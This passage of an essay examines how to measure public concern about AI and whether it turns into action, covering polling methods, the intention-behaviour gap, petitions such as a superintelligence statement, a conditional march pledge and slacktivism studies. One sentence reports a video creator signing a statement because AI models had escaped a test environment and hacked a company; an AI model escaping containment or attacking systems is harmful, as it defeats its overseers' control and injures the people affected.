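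Ratings capture lower priorities as well as top ones, but people can rate every issue as important, so the order of the issues is more informative than the percentages. Ratings seem to give most issues higher percentages than open questions do. AI was rated a priority by 35%, while technology got 1% in the open question. The gap for healthcare is nearly as large in relative terms, with 69% in AP-NORC's list and 3% in Gallup's September answers. AI ranked well behind the Iran war, which suggests it is a real but secondary priority for about a third of adults.

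Some people give higher ratings to everything. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. If Democrats also rated AI higher, that alone wouldn't show that AI ranked higher among their priorities. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of AI.

Asking people to choose their top three issues from a list forces them to leave some out. *Voters Say*, from America's New Majority Project, reports a poll in which 26% of voters picked the cost of living as their top issue and 57% included it in their top three. An advocacy group published these figures, but one would expect a gap between them because voters could pick three issues instead of one. A campaigner would want both figures for AI, since people who rank it third might rank it first after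 a month of bad news.

A poll that asks people to choose from a list of issues can't show where AI ranks if AI isn't on the list, and many lists leave it out. Research!America's top-three question had no AI option, although it included "loss of global leadership in science and technology". Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters to choose one of eight issues, which included energy policy and climate change but not AI.

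How a pollster divides the list of issues matters almost as much. Political Wire's *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (2026) quotes a CNBC survey in which 36% of registered voters chose government corruption as one of the country's most important issues, 34% chose the cost of food, and 23% chose gas prices. If CNBC had combined food and gas into "prices", and everyone who chose either had chosen the new option, prices would have come first unless nearly everyone who chose gas had also chosen food. A pollster could lower AI's rank by splitting it into loss of control, jobs, misuse and data centers, or raise it by combining them. Splitting is still better for measuring depth, because the combined figure doesn't show what people want done.

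Politicians may also misjudge what voters would choose. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers in the spring to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters. Of these staffers, 93% picked inflation and 6% picked AI or data centers. Their guesses aren't evidence of how high the public ranks AI, but they suggest why a member of Congress might postpone an AI bill.

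### Making people choose

Best-worst questions prevent people from rating everything highly. Each screen shows a different combination of four or five issues, and the person picks the most and least important. With 12 issues in groups of four, nine screens are enough to show each issue three times. A simple score for AI is calculated by subtracting the number of times a person picked it as least important from the number of times they picked it as most important, then dividing the result by the number of times they saw it. In the nine-screen design, a person who never picked AI as most important and once picked it as least important would give it a score of −1/3.

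Adam Finn and Jordan Louviere introduced the method in *Determining the Appropriate Response to Evidence of Public Concern* (1992), which compared concern about food safety with concern about other public issues. The method ranks the whole list, including the middle, where AI may well be. But the scores are only relative, so someone who cares deeply about all 12 issues can get the same scores as someone who cares little about any of them.

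Quadratic voting shows more about how strongly people prefer one issue to another. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed it for real collective decisions, and survey researchers have adapted it. Each person gets a fixed budget of credits, say 100, to spend on votes for or against proposals. One vote on a proposal takes 1 credit, two take 4, and *n* votes take *n*².

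Here is how Dana, the invented respondent from Ohio, and her illustrator brother-in-law might each spend 100 credits. All their votes are in favor.

| Proposal | Dana's votes | Cost | Brother-in-law's votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper care for the elderly | 7 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Lower grocery prices | 6 | 36 | 3 | 9 |
| No data centers in the town | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety tests for advanced AI | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
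| Help for workers replaced by AI | 1 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Total | | 99 | | 100 |

Each extra vote on a proposal takes more credits than the one before. The *n*th vote takes 2*n* − 1 credits, so the brother-in-law spent 17 on his ninth vote for helping workers. With 16 credits, he could have raised his votes for care for the elderly from three to five. His choice shows he valued one more vote for workers above two more for care, which a "very important" rating could not reveal.

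The squared cost also encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. Someone who cares twice as much about one proposal as another should buy about twice as many votes on it, because the last vote on each then brings the same benefit per credit. If every vote cost one credit, people would do best to spend all 100 credits on their favorite proposal.

Charlotte Cavaillé, Daniel Chen and Karine Van der Straeten compared this method with ordinary rating scales in *Who Cares?* (2024) and found that it was better at identifying people who felt strongly, which may help predict who will act. However, the votes in a survey decide nothing, so people have little reason to spend their credits carefully. The arithmetic is also tiring without software that keeps a running total. Everyone receives the same budget, so a person who cares little about politics spends as many credits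 as an activist.

In a conjoint experiment, people make trade-offs between issues without having to rank them. The researcher creates pairs of imaginary candidates and randomly varies their positions on issues such as AI safety tests, taxes and healthcare. Each person picks one candidate from each of several pairs. Because the positions are random, the researcher can estimate how much support a candidate gains, on average, by favoring safety tests, and compare that with the gain from a popular position on healthcare.

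Choosing between imaginary candidates is closer to a real decision than giving a rating is, and people who want to look well informed can't easily tell which choice would impress the researcher. But the profiles show every respondent the candidates' AI policies, which many real voters would never learn. The average result can also hide how strongly people care. Suppose a candidate who supports safety tests beats one who opposes them in 55% of pairs. Everyone might lean slightly toward the supporter, or 10% of people might always choose the supporter while the other 90% ignore AI and split evenly, since 10 plus half of 90 is also 55. Only the second case would help a campaign much, because some people would be choosing on AI policy alone. *What Do We Learn About Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022), by Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik, warns that the average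 mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it.

### Issue publics

That intense 10% would be what Converse called an "issue public", people who care a great deal about one subject and may pay little attention to others. Jon Krosnick developed the idea in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), arguing that most people attach great personal importance to only a few policy issues, and that their attitudes on those issues are more stable and have more influence on which candidates they prefer.

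National averages can hide groups that are much more concerned about an issue than the public as a whole. In Gallup's July poll, 12% of Americans named immigration as the most important problem, including 24% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats. A group concentrated in a few places is even easier to miss. Suppose developers plan data centers in counties with 2% of the country's adults, and half of them name data centers as the country's biggest problem. Their answers would add only 1 percentage point to the national figure, and a poll of 1,200 people would include about 24 people from those counties.

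An issue can mobilize people even when few of them name it in Gallup's series. In September, 1% of Americans named abortion and fewer than 0.5% named guns, about the same as technology. Both issues have supported national lobbies and large marches for decades. One percent of American adults is about 2.7 million people, far more than any protest about AI has attracted. But abortion and guns have churches, clubs and long-established organizations to turn concern into action. AI has far fewer such groups, so a similar share of concerned people may produce less activity.

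Finding an AI issue public requires larger samples or better-targeted questions. In a typical Gallup poll, a 1% share is about 12 people, too few to describe. Combining nine polls of 1,200 people each would yield about 65 if the average share were 0.6%, enough for a rough idea of their age and party. A pollster could also ask everyone how important AI is to them personally, then ask those who choose the highest answer which harm they have in mind. Without the second question, the pollster could treat parents worried about chatbots, illustrators worried about work and homeowners worried about a substation as a single "AI public", even though these groups have little in common.

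### Searches and news coverage

Search data offer a daily check that doesn't depend on a pollster's wording. Google Trends reports how common a search term is relative to its own peak, on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?* (2013), Jonathan Mellon compared searches with Gallup's most-important-problem answers and found that the two moved together for some issues but not others, so each issue needs its own test.

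Search data is particularly hard to interpret for AI, because most people who search for "AI" probably want to use it. Searches for "AI extinction" are closer to the concern, but some come from students researching essays. Search interest is also reported on a relative scale, so a score of 100 could represent a small number of searches. Researchers could learn more from where people search. If searches for "data center zoning" rose in one Ohio county but not in similar counties, that would be fairly good evidence that an issue public was forming there, since few people look up zoning without a practical reason.

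News coverage is a weaker check. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), and found that the issues the voters considered most important closely matched those emphasized in the news. The coverage could have influenced the voters, or journalists and voters could have been responding to the same events. AI coverage also includes product launches, share prices and mathematical proofs, which don't necessarily worry people. News about AI has been heavy for much of 2026, but the share of Gallup respondents naming technology has barely changed, so coverage alone has evidently not been enough to make many people name AI first.

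## Judging what a stated intention to act is worth

Someone who names AI as the country's biggest problem may still have no plan to do anything about it. Researchers can get closer to measuring action by asking people whether they intend to write to a legislator, join a march or give money. But people often don't do what they say they will, which psychologists call the intention-behavior gap. Dana, the invented respondent who meant to reply to a protest invitation and never did, is a typical case.

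Most studies of the gap between intention and action concern health, because researchers can ask people whether they plan to exercise or attend a cancer screening and find out a few weeks later whether they did. Economists have found a similar gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay, which they call hypothetical bias. Political scientists can use official records to check whether people who said they would vote did so. Few researchers have checked whether people who said they would join a protest went, though studies of the Dutch peace movement in the 1980s are an exception.

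### How often people do what they intend

Paschal Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies that measured people's intentions first and their behavior later. The average correlation between the two was 0.53, according to Sheeran and Webb's *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016).

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing how strongly people intend to do something would not help predict who does it, and at 1 it would allow a perfect prediction. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that goes along with variation in intentions. Psychologists conventionally call 0.53 a large correlation, but that share is only 28%.

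Sheeran also divided people in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports that a median of 47% of those who intended to act did not, and a median of 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. These percentages are consistent with a large correlation between intention and action. If half of a group intended to act, and 53% of them did so compared with 7% of the others, the correlation would be 0.50.

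Research on exercise has repeatedly found a gap of about this size. Rhodes and de Bruijn's 2013 meta-analysis, *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, put it at 48%. Another review put it at 47.6%, and 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarizes medical research, gives that review's figures for all four groups.

| | Exercised as much as the study asked about | Did not |
|---|---|---|
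| Intended to | 38.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to | 4.2% | 26.0% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because the review averaged each one separately. Most of the mismatch between intentions and actions comes from people who intended to exercise and didn't.

When few people intend to act, a larger share of those who do act had no prior intention. Suppose 500 of a town's 10,000 adults say they will write to their senator about AI. If Sheeran's medians apply, 265 of the 500 (53%) write, along with 665 (7%) of the 9,500 who had no such intention, so most of the letters come from people whom a poll would have counted as inactive. The 7% is surely too high for letters about AI, since clinics send reminders about screening and nobody sends reminders to write to a senator. At 0.5%, only about 48 of the 9,500 would write. A forecast for a rare act therefore depends heavily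 on how often people act without having planned to, which a poll of intentions can't measure.

### When a campaign changes intentions

People who already run three times a week usually intend to keep running, so a correlation between intention and running doesn't show whether strengthening someone's intention would get them to run. Experiments can test this. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behavior with that of a control group.

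On average, the treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behavior by *d* = 0.36. The standardized effect *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If people rated their intentions from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.66 would raise the average by about one point. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average treated person would have a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group. The equivalent figure for the effect on behavior is 64%, and it would be 50% if the treatments had no effect.

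Behavior therefore changed about half as much as intentions did, and some of that change may not have come from intentions. In another 15 experiments, treatments barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but still changed behavior by 0.20, according to Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*. Those treatments must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people more confident that they could do what the researchers asked. The gap between the effects on intentions and behavior also varies. In 11 experiments on physical activity, the effect was 0.45 on intentions but only 0.15 on behavior. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41.

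Campaigners often start by trying to change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about human extinction and similar catastrophes from AI. Their median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterward, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. These are large changes for one event, but they are changes in belief among people interested enough to attend.

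Conner and Norman also describe a meta-analysis of 87 interventions, which changed attitudes by 0.47 on average and behavior by 0.38. These results may not apply to concern about AI, because research of this kind usually measures attitudes toward an act, such as exercising more often. Someone can become convinced that AI is dangerous without becoming more favorable toward writing to a senator.

### Asking about the exact act

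In *Attitude–Behavior Relations* (1977), Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein set out the general principle that a question predicts an act best when it specifies the act's four elements: the action itself, its target, its context (including the place) and its time.

In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported a study of women's use of the contraceptive pill over two years. The women's attitudes toward birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill. The correlation rose as the attitude measured became more specific, to 0.32 for attitudes toward the pill, 0.53 for attitudes toward using it, and 0.57 for attitudes toward using it during the next two years.

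A poll question such as "Would you take action to make AI safer?" leaves all four elements open. One respondent may say yes thinking of a petition, and another thinking of using chatbots less. People who filled in Pull The Plug's form for the London march agreed to a particular action, cause, city and date. Registering took only a minute, but their answers match the event closely.

The target needs particular care in questions about AI. A homeowner who intends to speak against a data center at a county meeting may not intend to join a protest about loss of control, and a question about "AI protests" would combine the two.

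A researcher can learn little about other acts from a question closely matched to one act. Someone who can't come to London on December 5 might still donate in January. To learn about a person's general readiness to act, a researcher would do better to ask about a range of acts and then count how many the person carries out over several months.

Research on protest doesn't always follow the principle. Manalastas's 2020 thesis, *Why Do People Take Action on Behalf of Groups?*, reviewed more than 600 studies of collective action, which means what people do to advance a group's interests. In one well-matched study, Blackwood and Louis (2012) asked people whether they intended to take five actions in the next four weeks, then asked a month later whether they had taken them. In a poorly matched one, van Zomeren and colleagues asked about intentions to take seven kinds of action but recorded only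 whether people signed a petition. Ideally, Manalastas would have scored the studies on all four elements, but many reported too little detail, so the thesis rates each match only as high or low.

The verb in the question matters too. Manalastas distinguishes between intending, expecting and being willing to do something. A parent with a sick child may intend to march but not expect to. Willingness is openness to an opportunity that may never come, so a person can be willing to write a letter of protest without ever thinking of writing one. Willingness may be the most relevant measure for an organizer about to ask people for help, because mobilizable concern means acting when someone asks. But the number of people who say they are willing is likely to be much higher than the number who will act without being asked.

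### What makes an intention more reliable

Past behavior is one of the most useful things to ask about. Conner and Norman report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behavior across 465 studies, somewhat lower than Sheeran's figure. In the 239 studies that accounted for past behavior, the correlation fell to 0.22. Much of the correlation therefore comes from people who plan to continue what they already do.

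Few people have taken any action on AI that they could continue, so their intentions should be discounted more heavily. Sheeran and Webb explain that experience makes intentions more stable up to a point, after which habit takes over and intentions matter less. Hardly anyone can have protested about AI often enough for it to become a habit. A pollster could ask whether respondents have marched or written to a legislator about any other issue, which would at least identify people who know how to do so.

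Stability is another sign that people are likely to act on their intentions. In a 2007 study by Conner and Godin, intentions had a correlation of 0.60 with behavior among people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 among those with relatively unstable ones. Squaring these correlations shows that intentions accounted for 36% of the variation in behavior in the more stable group and 7% in the less stable one. Stability also seems to explain why some other signs predict behavior, including how certain people are of their intentions and how much they expect to regret not acting.

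In a study of COVID-19 precautions, strong intentions predicted behavior better than weak ones, but only because they were more stable, ranked higher among people's priorities and conflicted less with their other plans. Few published AI polls interview the same people twice, so most can't show whether intentions are stable, but a pollster can still ask what else people plan to do that week. If the finding holds for AI, someone who intends to attend a rally but ranks AI tenth among their concerns can't be counted on to go.

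Specific plans help because many people forget what they intended to do. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young adults forgot after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when the researchers divided their attention. Planning when, where and how to act makes forgetting less likely. Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention, and it has the form "If it is 10 a.m. on Saturday, I will walk to the station."

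In a 1999 test described by Prestwich and colleagues, researchers asked half of the participants to plan how they would collect a coupon from a nearby room, and the other half to plan how they would spend it. In the first group, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% in the second. The benefit of planning could be smaller for protests, because a march in another city is much harder to reach than a nearby room, or larger if there is more to plan.

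A pollster could ask people who say they will attend a rally how they will get there. Those who can name a train are probably more likely to attend than those who haven't thought about it. But the question may itself prompt people to make a plan. If it does, the people in the poll will attend more often than similar people who weren't polled, so the poll will be a poor guide to everyone else.

Studies disagree about whether people who feel in control of an act are more likely to follow through on an intention to do it. One would expect them to be, because people carry out more of their intentions when the act is easier. People in more deprived circumstances also carry out fewer of their intentions to behave healthily, perhaps because they have less time and money. People may be poor judges of how difficult something will be, so for a protest, it may be more useful to ask about facts, such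 as whether they work on Saturdays or live within an hour's travel, than to ask how confident they feel about attending.

### Intentions to protest

Psychologists who study protest have relied heavily on intentions. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined earlier research in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* and counted support for protest, intentions to protest and protest itself as collective action. Even their "behavior" category included people's own reports of past protests. Such reports can't establish whether people identified with a movement before they protested, since marching with a movement may lead people to identify with it.

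*Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model of Why People Engage* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) is a much larger review, covering 403 samples and 123,707 people. It examines four motives: identifying with a group, feeling that the group suffers an injustice, believing that acting together can work (efficacy), and moral conviction. Its online supplement separates measures of behavior from measures of intention, and the intention category also seems to include general support for protest.

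| Motive | Results for intentions | Results for behavior | Correlation with intentions | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 210 | 72 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 226 | 49 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 183 | 48 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Morality | 73 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Of these 871 results, 692 (79%) concern intentions. One study can supply several results, so this is not exactly the share of studies that measured only intentions, but it suggests that most studies never recorded an act. The other 21% include self-reports and acts as easy as signing a petition, so there is even less evidence about protest that takes substantial effort or risk.

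Three of the four motives correlate clearly less with behavior than with intentions. A belief that acting together can work accounts for 16% of the variation in intentions but only about 6% of the variation in behavior. Morality seems to be an exception, but that comparison rests on only ten results for behavior. Some of the drop may be a statistical effect, because correlations with rare, yes-or-no acts tend to be low. Climate researchers have found the same pattern, and *Correlates of Collective Behavioral Engagement* describes predictors of behavior as almost always weaker than predictors of intentions.

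These correlations are a reason to be wary when a survey finds a strong link between, say, anger at AI companies and willingness to protest, because the link between anger and actual protest would probably be weaker. An organizer can't use them to predict how many people who intend to march will turn up, because they relate motives, rather than intentions, to protest.

### What the AI message test measured

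Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 best-worst questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

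Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The test had no theme for data centers, so it can't show how opposition to data centers compares with the other concerns.

The researchers did not observe any of these people signing a petition, contacting a representative or doing anything else about AI. The scores record which messages people preferred. The paper describes them as evidence of what would mobilize people, but people can find a message compelling without intending to act on it. The test also fails Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, because "taking action" could mean signing a petition or writing a letter, and the researchers specified no recipient, place or date.

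Because best-worst scores are relative, the low score for existential risk means only that people usually preferred the other messages. Some of those people may still be ready to act on messages about existential risk.

Averages can also hide a small group that is unusually ready to act. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people find a message about jobs the most compelling, and 1% of them would join a march. That is four marchers. If only 50 people prefer a message about extinction but 10% of them would march, that is five. The test did not measure how many people would march, so nobody knows whether the real figures are similar.

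Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can also change a theme's score. The mental health average was low largely because of a single line about AI as a therapist, and without it the average rose to about zero, the middle of the scale. The three messages about existential risk may not have been the best available either. Still, messages about jobs and children did well across different styles, so their lead is less likely to be due to the wording of particular messages.

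The paper's focus groups raise a doubt about the message that did best. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected political action with the risk to their own work, and often saw retraining as their responsibility. Concern about jobs may therefore lead some people to retrain rather than take political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups by their views and picked out two as especially promising for campaigns. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily but worry about their jobs, and "World Guardians" worry more about society as a whole.

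The case for approaching these groups is stronger than the case for any particular message, because it draws on people's reported civic activity as well as their opinions. Tech-Positive Urbanites report protesting much more often than average, and World Guardians report often voting and signing petitions. Given how much past behavior matters, it makes sense to ask them first. But these self-reports are about politics in general, and the survey did not test whether either group would act on AI.

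The paper's Google search data come closest to recording behavior. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news of several deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. Searching takes seconds and can reflect curiosity as easily as commitment, and the data cannot show whether the people who searched resembled the survey respondents. The researchers acknowledge that search patterns may not predict sustained mobilization, and they recommend tracking donations to civil society organizations or the organizations' membership records instead.

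## Interpreting petitions and pledges

Signing a petition is better evidence of commitment than telling a pollster what one intends to do, but only slightly, because signing takes so little effort. People sign *The Human Statement*, a call for human control of powerful AI from the campaign group Ekō, by entering a name, an email address and a country. By early September 2026, 340,000 people had signed it.

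### What a signature leaves unknown

A signature shows, at most, that someone put their name to a text on a particular day. Signing takes about the same effort for everyone, but some people risk more by doing it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An engineer who signs such a text could annoy a manager or lose a promotion, while a retired teacher would risk nothing. But senior executives also signed this statement, which probably made signing safer for everyone below them.

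People can sign the same text with different harms in mind. Online video creators are promoting Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a statement that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and that countries should agree to slow down. One creator signed because AI models had escaped a test environment and hacked a company. Another signed to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. The text is about loss of control, but counting all three as mainly afraid of that would be a mistake.

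Petition owners also have to work out which signers are real. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Pranksters added false names, including Xi Jinping's. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* now lists 31,810 signatories. The institute checks signatures with email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. These checks would stop a crude bot but might well miss one person with two email addresses. The organizers of the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, publish more detail by showing beside each name whether they checked it through a verified email address or ORCID, a system of ID numbers for researchers.

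The size of a petition also depends on how many people see it. On September 10, 2026, someone started Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, an open letter to the US Senate that people can sign by text message. It had 645 signers about a week later. FLI has collected more than 100 times as many signatures for a similar demand, with help from celebrities and worldwide press coverage. We can infer almost nothing from this difference about how many people want a ban.

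Knowing how many people saw each petition would help in interpreting its signature count. If 70,000 people signed a petition that 5 million saw, the signing rate was 1.4%. If only 200,000 saw it, the rate was 35%, which would suggest much wider agreement among the people it reached. Petition owners often know how many people opened the signing page, but they rarely publish the figure.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

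On October 22, 2025, FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it.

The website for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures on July 26, 2026. This is the latest dated count, but it conflicts with earlier ones. The figures below come from Fortune (2025), the institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, Zvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the institute's websites.

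| Date | Signatures | Where the count appeared |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Fortune |
| Later that day | More than 15,000 | FLI post, reprinted in the newsletter |
| Soon after the launch | 32,214 | Zvi |
| About the end of October | Almost 65,000 | FLI newsletter |
| February 12, 2026 | 134,015 | FLI main website |
| June 17, 2026 | 134,015 | FLI main website |
| July 26, 2026 | 71,390 | Statement website |

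There must be a reason the reported total grew steadily and then fell by 62,625. FLI may have removed duplicates or unconfirmed names, or one website may have shown an old number. Until FLI explains the difference, the safest description is "at least 70,000 signatures".

About 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures came from Ekō's copy of the petition. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, the forum user plex (2025) thought Ekō's version involved less checking and gave signers more privacy. If the two organizations did not compare their lists, anyone who signed both versions would count twice.

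The famous signers should be counted separately. The newsletter names eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The launch-day list had about 1,000 people, or 1.4% of the 71,390 signers, and most of them had presumably been invited. Their signatures are evidence that concern about superintelligence extends to prominent people with very different politics, but FLI chose whom to approach, and outsiders don't know how many refused. The other 70,000 or so signers are members of the public who found the statement through the news, a video or a friend.

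Even the invited signers disagreed about what they had signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Many members of the public who signed probably thought it was a ban.

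The institute's own poll found that 64% of US adults thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it was provably safe and controllable. That is roughly 170 million people, so even if every signer were American, only about 1 in 2,400 of those who agreed would have signed. Most of the others have probably never seen the petition, so not signing it doesn't mean their concern is shallow.

Petitions usually gain most of their signatures quickly. *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (2017), a study of official UK and US petition sites by Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts, found that interest in a petition typically faded within hours or days, and that more than 99% of the British petitions never reached 10,000 signatures. By that standard the FLI statement did extremely well. But if the July count is right, about nine-tenths of its signatures date from the first ten days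 or so, and the petition can't show whether those people are still concerned a year later.

### The pledge to march on Washington

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, invites readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The page had 711 pledges in early 2026, when its designer appealed for more, and 1,056 on May 31. It also counted 1,896 people who had asked for news, which did not require a pledge.

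A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if a stated number of others promise too. It is designed for situations in which people would join a large crowd but not a small one. Suppose 120,000 people would travel to Washington for a march of 100,000, but none of them would travel for a march of 500. If each expects the others to stay home, they all stay home, even though there are enough of them to hold the large march. A conditional pledge lets them find out whether enough others would go. Anyone who would attend the large march can safely pledge, because nobody has to travel unless 100,000 people pledge.

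Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same rule for money. They charge backers only if the project reaches its target, so nobody pays for a project that has raised too little to go ahead.

The organizers believe that a small march could "send the wrong message", but people who discussed the plan online were divided. Some thought a march of 10,000 would attract attention and make the next one larger, and one pointed out that Greta Thunberg's school strike began with a single teenager. The designer expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, and did not want to ask famous supporters for the same favor twice. One supporter would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000. Both sides could be right, since committed activists will turn up to a small protest but the mildly concerned may not.

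Even 100,000 pledges would not guarantee a crowd of 100,000. March organizers can only email the people who pledged, whereas Kickstarter can charge its backers' cards. In the health studies that Sheeran combined, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not. At that rate, 100,000 pledges would produce 53,000 marchers, and the organizers would need about 189,000 pledges to expect 100,000 people. Anyone who expects a smaller crowd has a reason to stay at home, because they pledged to join a crowd of 100,000.

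Another difficulty is that people pledge to be free on a date that hasn't been chosen. The organizers aim to give at least a month's notice, or less in an emergency. One reader of the plan estimated that, even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all days would be feasible. Registering for an event with a fixed date avoids this problem.

The Free State Project shows what can happen after a conditional pledge reaches its threshold. In 2001 its founder, Jason Sorens, proposed that libertarians promise to move to a single state within five years if 20,000 people did the same. Supporters chose New Hampshire, and the project reached 20,000 pledges in February 2016. By 2022, about 6,200 participants had moved, fewer than a third of those who had pledged. Moving to another state is much harder than spending a day in Washington, and some participants had pledged more than a decade before the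 project reached its threshold. But the march pledge could also take years to reach its own. Between the designer's appeal and the end of May, 345 people signed it, and at that pace the rest would take something like a century.

A low count doesn't show that few people would march. The designer described the pledge as a low-effort experiment that the organizers might promote seriously later, and the page asks people to endorse the book's stark claims, which some potential marchers reject. Sign-ups can also rise suddenly, as they did for PauseAI's British branch in September. The 1,056 pledges are an unusually clear sign of which harm people fear, since hardly anyone would make this pledge because of data center noise.

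### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

Organizers often defend petitions as a first step. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked California homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yards. Nearly half of those who had first been asked to sign a petition agreed, compared with about 17% of those who had received no earlier request. One explanation is that people who do a small favor come to see themselves as helpful and want to act consistently. But signing a petition could also make people less likely to do more, because they may feel that they have done their part.

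*The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, examines when a token show of support leads people to give more help later. In one experiment on a Canadian campus, some people received a free poppy to wear in honor of veterans, some received one in an envelope, and others received nothing. Another researcher then asked everyone to donate to veterans. People given a poppy in an envelope donated an average of 86 cents, compared with 34 cents for those wearing one and 15 cents for those who received nothing. Across the experiments, which also used petitions and Facebook groups, people helped more after showing support privately than after showing it publicly. The researchers suggest that a public token already makes people look good to others, while a private one makes them think about their own values. The difference was smaller among people who already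 felt close to the cause.

In three experiments reported in *Substitute or Stepping Stone?* (2015), Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein found that taking part in an easy online action made people less willing to join a panel discussion or a demonstration and less likely to sign a petition. Participants seemed to feel that they had already contributed substantially to their group. However, the experiments measured only people's intentions to join a discussion or demonstration, so they are weaker evidence about whether people would actually demonstrate.

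Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh reported the reverse in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (2013). They invited people to sign an online petition, then gave them a chance to donate to charity. Signers were more likely than non-signers to donate to a charity related to the petition. Non-signers gave more to an unrelated charity, perhaps to make up for refusing to sign. But participants chose whether to sign, and people who already cared more about the issue would be more likely both to sign and to donate. Signers could therefore have donated at a higher rate even if signing had no effect.

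These results conflict less than they seem to. In the poppy experiment, public supporters gave less than private ones but no less than people who had received nothing, so the public token was a weak first step toward giving rather than a substitute for it. Only Schumann and Klein found that a small act replaced larger ones, and their comparison was the best suited to detecting this because it did not depend on people choosing whether to take part. None of the three studies followed people for months or gave them the chance to join a real march, so we can't use them to estimate what share of AI petition signers will join one.

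For AI campaigns, the poppy result suggests that people who sign privately may be more willing to help later than those who sign publicly. FLI or Ekō could test this cheaply by randomly offering signers either a public or a private listing, then sending both groups the same request a month later. Ekō currently shows a signer's first name to anyone who opens their personal link, and asks each signer to pass the statement to three others. This helps collect signatures but could make people feel early on that they have done enough.

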